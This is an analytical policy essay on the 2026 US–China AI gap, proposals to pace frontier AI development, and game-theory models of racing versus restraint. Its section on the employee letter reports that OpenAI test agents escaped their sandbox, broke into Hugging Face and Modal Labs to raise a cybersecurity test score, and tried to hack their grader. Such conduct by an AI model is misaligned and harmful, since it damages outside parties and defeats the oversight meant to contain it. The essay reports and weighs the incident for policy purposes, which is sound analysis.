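| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis' index | 1 to 3 months |
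| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, from Epoch AI's method | 4 to 6 months |
| December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | Artificial Analysis | 18 points |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. American developers made every frontier model in those years.

The estimates are less precise than they look. The 90 percent margin of error on scaling01's score for Kimi K3 is more than four points wide, which is almost four months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. The estimates also depend on how points are converted into months. Epoch reported in 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were eight points and four months behind closed ones. Dividing the eight points by the longer-run rate of 14 points a year would have given seven months.

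### Why the estimates disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. By the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, not eight. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro did about as well as American models in competition mathematics but scored 44 percent on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI explains that Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models, so it isn't a neutral party. But it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly, and its method doesn't always favour American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier, a smaller lag than V4 Pro's.

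Opinions varied even more over Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months American officials relied on might have collapsed. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, whose headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks, cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". A single figure for the gap averages over large differences between tasks. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking for building the visible parts of websites, but it scored 39 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, where some American models came close to 90, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports. British and American government testers also found it significantly weaker than the best models at hacking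 tasks, in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Percentages are a worse measure of the gap than months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily gave a figure of 3 percent in October. A percentage can understate the gap when a test is easy, because the test has no harder questions on which the better model could extend its lead. V4 Pro scored 97 and GPT-5.5 scored 100 on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, so the gap on that test would be 3 percent however much better GPT-5.5 is.

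By December, however, no Chinese model was left in the top ten of the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap in January had been four points, but Artificial Analysis had since introduced a new version of the index with more unpublished questions and more long, complex tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Huxiu also reports, though, that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. In late November, Ahmed (2026) had suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months.

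#### Models the public can't use

Measurements that start from a release date leave out the time a model spends inside the company before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but scaling01 notes that Anthropic employees had been using a model of that name since 24 February. Fable 5, a public model that scaling01 estimates is almost as capable, followed in June. Counting from first internal use instead of Fable 5's release would add three and a half months to the lag of a Chinese model that matched it. Chinese developers also hold models back while regulators examine them, but scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing adds about a month to the true gap.

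The right starting date depends on the reason for asking. A business choosing a supplier cares about the models it can buy, while a government worried about cyberattacks, or about AI that speeds up AI research, cares about all the models its rival's developers have, including unreleased ones.

#### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than discovering the same abilities by trial and error. Within days of R1 becoming famous, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented large distillation campaigns, which spread their requests over many accounts to hide who was behind them.

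Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, wants to prevent these campaigns but doesn't think they fully explain Chinese progress. Distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers. The DeepSeek method described above is a good example, because a program that checks answers can reward solutions that no rival model has produced.

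Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but catching up is usually easier than leading, and developers may also have trained for the abilities the index tests. It is also unclear why the gap widened in late 2026. American companies had begun to block distillation, but they had also released several strong models, and the index had changed.

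tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities that China produces with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. The usual lag mixes the two. If a large part comes from American models, a six-month lag does not mean that China would reach today's American level in six months if American models disappeared. It might take much longer.

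### What a steady lag hides

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, mostly software tasks, were doubling every 3.6 months.

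If Chinese models stay six months behind and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, American models will be able to complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as Chinese models can (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). METR's earlier estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, which would make the ratio only 1.8 for the same lag.

| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
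|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The six-month gap here is illustrative. It matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, but the gap seems to have grown since.

The change is more dramatic when measured in hours. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about one hour, and a follower six months behind would have managed 33 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models reached 27 hours, or more than three working days for a person, and the follower would have managed eight and a half hours, or about one working day. A customer would notice a large difference between the two when asking for a whole piece of software, but none when asking for a summary of an email.

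Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar acceleration on its index, where scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* guesses that K3 was about six months behind, and also says that each month now brings more progress than it used to.

### Whether a lead lasts

The innovation race narrative assumes that leaders keep some reward after others match them, but no company can charge much extra for an ability that a cheaper rival offers a few weeks later. DeepSeek's quick imitation of o1 is evidence against that assumption. Graylin says that the benchmark leader changes every week or two, and that leaders spend ten or even a hundred times as much as those who follow. When K3 came out, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios.

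American companies have nevertheless kept most of the revenue. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, earned $105 million in 2025, by CAISI's figures, while OpenAI's target for the same year was about $13 billion. This is partly because Z.ai gives its best models away and American businesses have more money to spend on software. But a 120-fold difference suggests that customers also care about having the best model or a familiar supplier.

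The followers' models do not always stay cheaper, either. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro cost less than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. But Huxiu reports that in December, GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. The price of a task is the price per word fragment multiplied by the number of fragments the model produces, so a model with a low price per fragment can be expensive to use if it reasons at length. Falling prices have therefore hurt the followers' main selling point as well as the leaders' profits.

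METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the strongest evidence that leads could grow. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. According to a figure Huxiu cites, Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 percent.

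If better models produce better research, a small lead could compound. Suppose the follower is six months behind and both sides improve at the same rate, and then only the leader's rate doubles. A year later, the follower would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current position. The usual measure of lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, would be only nine months, half as long, because the leader covered that distance at double speed.

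If both sides double their rate of progress, the lag falls from six months to three, even though the difference in ability hasn't changed. Readers could then make the opposite mistake and think the difference has shrunk.

METR's finding doesn't show which of these cases is happening. It concerns one company and well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Chinese researchers can use AI too, including American models where they can get access, but they have less compute for experiments and have to rely on older models for help. The growing gap on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2026 is what compounding would look like, but one month of data is too little to distinguish it from a cluster of American releases. The lag Epoch measures has varied between four and fourteen months before.

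### Cheaper models and more robots

Like Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Chan thinks Beijing isn't trying to win a race to general AI. He argues that Chinese industry as a whole is focusing more on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Chinese developers use several techniques to make their models more efficient. They rely heavily on a "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment. DeepSeek has also reduced the computing needed to relate each part of a long text to the others, and Z.ai has adopted its method. Moonshot and Alibaba store the numbers in their models with less precision, which saves memory, although some research finds that very low precision makes a model worse. American companies use such techniques too, but Chan thinks Chinese laboratories put more effort into them largely because export controls and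 a shortage of money leave them with less compute. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Open publication helps adoption, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

In robotics, Chan's evidence is mostly about manufacturing. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. China can also draw on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric cars. American companies lead in driverless cars and in some of the AI models that control robots, but Chan expects them to have more trouble with mass production. But Graylin counts about 150 Chinese companies making humanoids for a market of perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 robots a year, and doubts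 that most can survive.

At least some Chinese developers want to build frontier models as much as American ones do, and economise out of necessity rather than preference. Moonshot apparently made Kimi K3 as big as it could. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and was the largest open-weight model yet. Graylin also describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model of 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips.

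### Who is racing whom

China's developers compete mainly as companies. According to TIME, R1 set off a rush of investment as Chinese cities and regions tried to produce local champions. Gul describes a "rotating cast of dozens". Within 2026, the lead among Chinese developers passed from DeepSeek to Z.ai to Moonshot to MiniMax. A government running a single national race would be unlikely to fund so many versions of the same product.

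American companies compete with each other at least as intensely as they do with China. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The tenth-place model scored 51, 14 points behind the leader, and the best Chinese model was only four points lower. The American companies also compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers, while DeepSeek mostly does not compete with them for these.

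If AI research does compound, the first company to fall far behind might be American. scaling01 estimated that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, while Z.ai gained 16 and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. Anthropic's rate drops to 18 without the estimated score of one model, Mythos Preview. At either rate, Anthropic was pulling away from OpenAI about as quickly as from Moonshot.

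Chinese competition affects what American companies do. After R1 appeared, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The company launched o3-mini eleven days after R1, but it had told customers in December to expect that model around the end of January. In July 2026, a Chinese start-up's model, K3, ranked above every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index. A comparison by country would still have placed Google on the leading side.

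The innovation race narrative is right that effort and money concentrate at the frontier, and that being ahead has brought American companies far more revenue than being close behind has brought Chinese ones. But it is wrong to treat each country as one competitor. If every Chinese laboratory closed, Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete with each other and probably wouldn't slow down much. The distance to China matters more for a decision that applies to all American developers at once, because only such a decision prevents one developer from gaining on another by ignoring it.

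## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Employees of the leading American developers asked in July 2026 for the means to make that kind of decision, and by December several of their chief executives had publicly backed slowing down. Opponents answered that China would keep going. China's choice would depend on what Beijing thinks it could gain or lose, and Chinese officials and state media gave some indication of that in September.

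### From the employee letter to an outline for a law

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sealed test environment. They got onto the internet and broke into the computers of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that it might become necessary to "pace the rate of AI development".

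A week later, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but the letter didn't ask for a slowdown yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's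 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone and researchers could have learned little from studying them. He thinks researchers could now make good use of the extra time.

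His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

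In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

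Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each developer show adequate safeguards before passing a limit.

David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Karpf (2026) is suspicious for a similar reason in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he wants more regulation and Sacks wants less. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think such a company should set the pace for everyone.

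Parts of the plan fit the charge of regulatory capture, because a large company can afford evaluators and risk reports more easily than a small one, but other parts don't. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to regulate more strictly than Washington in most areas, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want protection from both stricter state rules and lawsuits. The waiting period would also most burden the company with the strongest model, which was probably Anthropic in late 2026.

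### How much time a delay buys

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and everyone else's work continue. The delay is also a poor test of whether a company can slow down without falling behind, because it gave competitors so little advantage.

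A serious slowdown would put much more of the American lead at risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the lead. If China doesn't slow down, gaining time conflicts with keeping the lead, because each month of American delay shortens it by a month. The usual Western estimate of the lead is six months, so a one-year delay would leave China six months ahead.

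A slowdown by American companies might also slow China. *America First*, an essay that calls its own argument speculative, suggests that Chinese releases may depend so heavily on the public capabilities of American models that American companies could slow the whole frontier by themselves. The table shows how a six-month lead would change if American developers worked at half their normal speed.

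| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Chinese speed | Time until the lead is gone | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| All | 50% | Never | No limit |

Nobody knows the real share, for the same reasons that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The essay adds that American companies could slow their public releases while slowing their internal research much less. That might protect their lead, but it wouldn't address Amodei's main fear. The swarm that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside a company, and companies would keep running such tests.

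### Containment, and a Chinese list of dangers

Chinese commentators quickly noticed that Amodei wanted to slow down and stay ahead. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of an article from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the call to slow down and Washington's refusal as two versions of one policy of containing China. It quotes Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, on the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was more diplomatic, warning that "fear-mongering" would hamper global governance of AI.

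Some evidence supports the charge. Amodei's September essay also called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. In an earlier paper, Anthropic hoped that democracies would use such measures to secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. Mowshowitz reports that the November essay backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Brookings quotes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development while placing "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

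But Amodei seems to want safety as well as an American lead. If he only wanted to contain China, he would have little reason to propose a law that binds American companies and can't bind Chinese ones. Beijing has less reason to care about his motives than about the terms on offer, which would leave China behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They recommend that Washington be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it would also support Global Times's claim that the aim is containment.

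Some writers on the other side of the argument think Washington is the one that won't restrain itself. An article in China-US Focus says American policy changed from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas" when Trump returned to office.

China's government does worry about AI. In the same weekend as Amodei's September essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. He listed six kinds of risk, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes roughly as follows:

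1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use generative AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it faster to find weaknesses in computer systems and to write malicious software.
3. **Espionage and data leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. **Technology restrictions.** Some countries limit access to advanced technology and equipment in the name of national security.
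5. **Weak governance.** AI is developing faster than laws and ethical standards.
6. **War.** Algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective strikes are.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the part of his list on cyberattacks, but didn't allege that anyone had used them against China. The list doesn't mention human extinction, as *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes. Chen recommends an early-warning platform, stronger security reviews, new laws, and more research on chips and software. In Cowhig's translation, *2026* (2026), he calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Rao's (2026) headline summarises Beijing's position: *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to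 slow development*.

This rejection is hard to explain under the diffusion game narrative. A country that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy should lose little from a slower frontier, because its hospitals and factories could still spend years putting existing models to use. Either Chinese leaders care more about the frontier than the narrative suggests, or they don't believe the Americans would slow down.

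### Racing and restraint as a game

US House Speaker Mike Johnson made the standard objection in September that a moratorium would cause America to lose its edge over China, according to Sputnik's reprint. A two-player game can show the assumptions behind this objection. Each country either restrains its frontier development or races. In each cell, the American payoff comes first and the Chinese payoff second.

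| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Johnson's objection is correct if these are the payoffs.

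If racing could cause a disaster that hurts both countries, whoever is responsible, then each side's payoff falls whenever at least one of them races. The expected loss to each is assumed here to be 1.5.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China also holds back (3 against 2.5), but it still does better by racing if China races (0.5 against −0.5). The game has become the Stag Hunt that Graylin and the Fortune essay describe.

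It is possible to calculate how confident each side has to be. Racing always brings one extra point, whatever the other country does. Restraint prevents the shared loss, L, but only if the other country also holds back. If q is the chance that it will, restraint is the better choice when

q·L > 1

With a loss of 1.5, a government needs to be more than 67 percent sure that its rival won't race. With a loss of 3, that threshold falls to 33 percent. If the loss is below 1, no amount of trust is enough. People who seem to disagree about whether the other side would race may therefore disagree about how dangerous racing is.

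The calculation assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If both racing doubled the loss to 3, each side would get −1 when both race, which is worse than the −0.5 from holding back alone. Restraint would then be each side's best choice whatever the rival did, so neither would need to trust the other. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from an AI ethics group at KU Leuven, likewise argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but it treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

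A Lowy Institute essay makes the most pessimistic case, describing a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's victory more. Because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize, it concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk". This follows only for a government that is sure its rival will race, since that government faces the danger whether or not it races too. If the rival is holding back, racing creates a danger that didn't exist, and sharing the danger doesn't make it smaller. A large enough prize could still make racing worthwhile. If racing alone brought 10 points instead of 4, the shared loss would have to exceed 7 before restraint made sense.

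### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of such a race. In it, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress equals its skill minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

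A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and its rival's safe success.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower stays behind only if s is no higher than d/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 percent.

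Surprisingly, disaster can be more likely in the model when the teams' skills are public. Suppose two complete enemies have skills anywhere between 0 and 1, all equally likely. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both skills are public, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Teams cut safety almost to nothing when they know they are close, but without that knowledge they can't tell whether a cut would win them the race.

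Published estimates of the capability gap are this kind of information, and by the model's logic a narrow gap should make everyone less careful. An article in Lawfare is more hopeful, arguing that a close race is the best time for a truce because rivals that get powerful AI together won't upset the balance of power. The model can't represent a truce because its teams can't make agreements. It also assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows a team down. The second assumption is sometimes wrong, because an unreliable AI system can be slow to put to use.

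### Arguments that restraint serves each side

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing but argues that they are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Deterrence by sabotage rests on the same assumptions, so a country that races invites an attack.

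Their second step is to argue that only a sudden leap in AI would give one state a decisive advantage, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. Developers are most likely to lose control during such a leap. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" (the second table above), in which they would race only if they expected others to.

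Their argument is strong against anyone who believes in decisive strategic advantage. It has little force against those who simply want America to stay ahead in technology, because someone who expects neither superintelligence nor a catastrophe has no reason to subtract the 1.5. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe wanting to stay ahead as the dominant view in American politics, and Johnson's remark about a competitive edge sounds like that view.

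Rendall and colleagues also warn that at most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the United States. The payoff tables don't show this danger because the 2 points each side gets when both race are an average over winning and losing. A government that hates the prospect of defeat should value that gamble at less than 2 points. Rendall and colleagues recommend that Washington improve AI safety by itself as well as through cooperation with Beijing.

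Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue most directly that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In the second table, restraint is rational for each country if it expects the other to hold back. Two RAND papers give less optimistic analyses. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, weigh the benefit of moving first against the perceived risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that two countries choosing only once would sabotage each other. The United States and China choose repeatedly, so each has a chance to reward restraint and punish cheating.

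### Whether the governments believe in a shared loss

The arguments for restraint all depend on both governments believing that racing endangers them, whichever country does it. Chen's list shows little sign of this belief. Most of the dangers on it come from other people's AI, such as American hacking models and the systems used by foreign intelligence agencies and hostile propagandists. If a country suffers the loss of 1.5 only when its rival races, then racing while the rival holds back is again worth 4, compared with 3 for restraint. When the rival races, racing is still better, at 0.5 compared with −0.5 for holding back. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and fear of AI gives each government a reason to build it faster.

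Chen's job may explain part of this, since a security minister is responsible for guarding against enemies. Xi Jinping's remark in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control suggests he sees some danger in China's own systems too, but he hasn't said the danger is great enough to justify slowing down.

The American government has been no more willing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that developers should answer for what they create, but staying ahead of China was important. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Americans who talk as if both countries would lose mostly run or work for AI companies, and they can't make commitments for their government.

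The two countries could cooperate without settling this. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in working with China on AI safety, even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. In the game, shared safety work would reduce the loss from racing. If the loss fell from 1.5 to 0.5, each side would get 1.5 when both race, up from 0.5. But holding back would no longer be the best response to the other side's restraint, because a side that raced alone would get 3.5. Successful safety work could therefore make a slowdown less necessary but harder to agree on.

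### Whether each side could check the other

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and if each side were confident enough that the other was constrained too. The game supports this argument. Suppose a government expects no shared loss, signs an agreement and then cheats. It gets 4 points if nobody notices. If its rival finds out early enough to race as well, both get 2. When the chance of being caught in time is above 50 percent, cheating yields less on average than the 3 points from keeping the agreement. If the government expects a shared loss of 0.5, that threshold falls to 25 percent. Good inspections can therefore make up for some lack of belief in a shared loss, as long as they work quickly.

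Speed is the difficult part, because Amodei and the letter want to pace automated research, and outsiders who can spot a data centre cannot tell whether its models are answering customers' questions or designing their successors. In 2026, the companies whose models speed up AI research also sell models to millions of customers. This suggests that a superintelligence project would be harder to distinguish from civilian AI, and less separate from the rest of the economy, than Katzke and Futerman expect.

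Evaluators inside the companies could see much more, and Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Martin and Kelly also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that outsiders can verify and audit frontier development. But Beijing would have to believe American evaluators' reports about American companies, and nobody has arranged to place evaluators inside DeepSeek or Moonshot. IFP recommends that Washington use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes in other countries build the technical capacity for them. Institutes in countries that both sides trust might be more convincing than American or Chinese inspectors.

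Inspections could also cause the problem that Armstrong and colleagues found, because inspectors who check whether a company obeys a limit will learn how far ahead or behind it is. Inspectors who report only compliance, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would reduce this danger.

Even with perfect inspections, the two countries would still have to decide what kind of limit to adopt. A waiting period that applied equally to both would keep China behind, so Goldstein and Salib's objection would apply. A ceiling on capability, which is closer to what Altman and Brockman suggested, would let China catch up while American companies waited at the limit. That should appeal more to Beijing and less to Washington. So far both governments have rejected a slowdown that an American company proposed along with tighter chip controls. Neither has offered the other an equal limit with inspections on both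 sides, so nobody yet knows whether China would race regardless.

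## China's AI Plus initiative and the spread of AI through each economy

China's biggest domestic AI programme is about using AI, although Beijing also rejected a slowdown in frontier development in September 2026. The programme, AI Plus, was launched in August 2025 and aims to bring AI into almost every industry and public service by 2035. Under the diffusion game narrative, such a programme should matter more than which country has the best model. The theory behind that narrative comes mainly from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who until recently argued that China was bad at spreading technology.

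### Why wide use might matter more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding asks why some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions. Ding thinks that quickly spreading a general-purpose technology through all of a country's industries matters more than inventing and dominating a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, which is the usual explanation.

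Such technologies spread slowly because each user has to adapt them. The first public power stations in London and New York opened in 1882, but electricity didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

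This kind of adaptation needs many competent engineers. People in any country can read about a discovery, but a paper mill that wants to use it needs someone nearby who understands both the discovery and paper mills. Ding therefore expects a country with broad technical training, common standards and close links between universities and companies to gain more than a country with a few brilliant laboratories.

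He tests the theory on three periods:

- **Britain in the First Industrial Revolution.** France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools. Britain had more mechanics and instrument makers who could build, repair and improve machinery in many trades.
- **The United States and Germany in the Second.** Both overtook Britain. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools, which American companies used to make interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, at a time when the best science was still European.
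- **Japan in the late twentieth century.** By the late 1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. It didn't. The United States trained more software engineers and used computers more widely across its economy.

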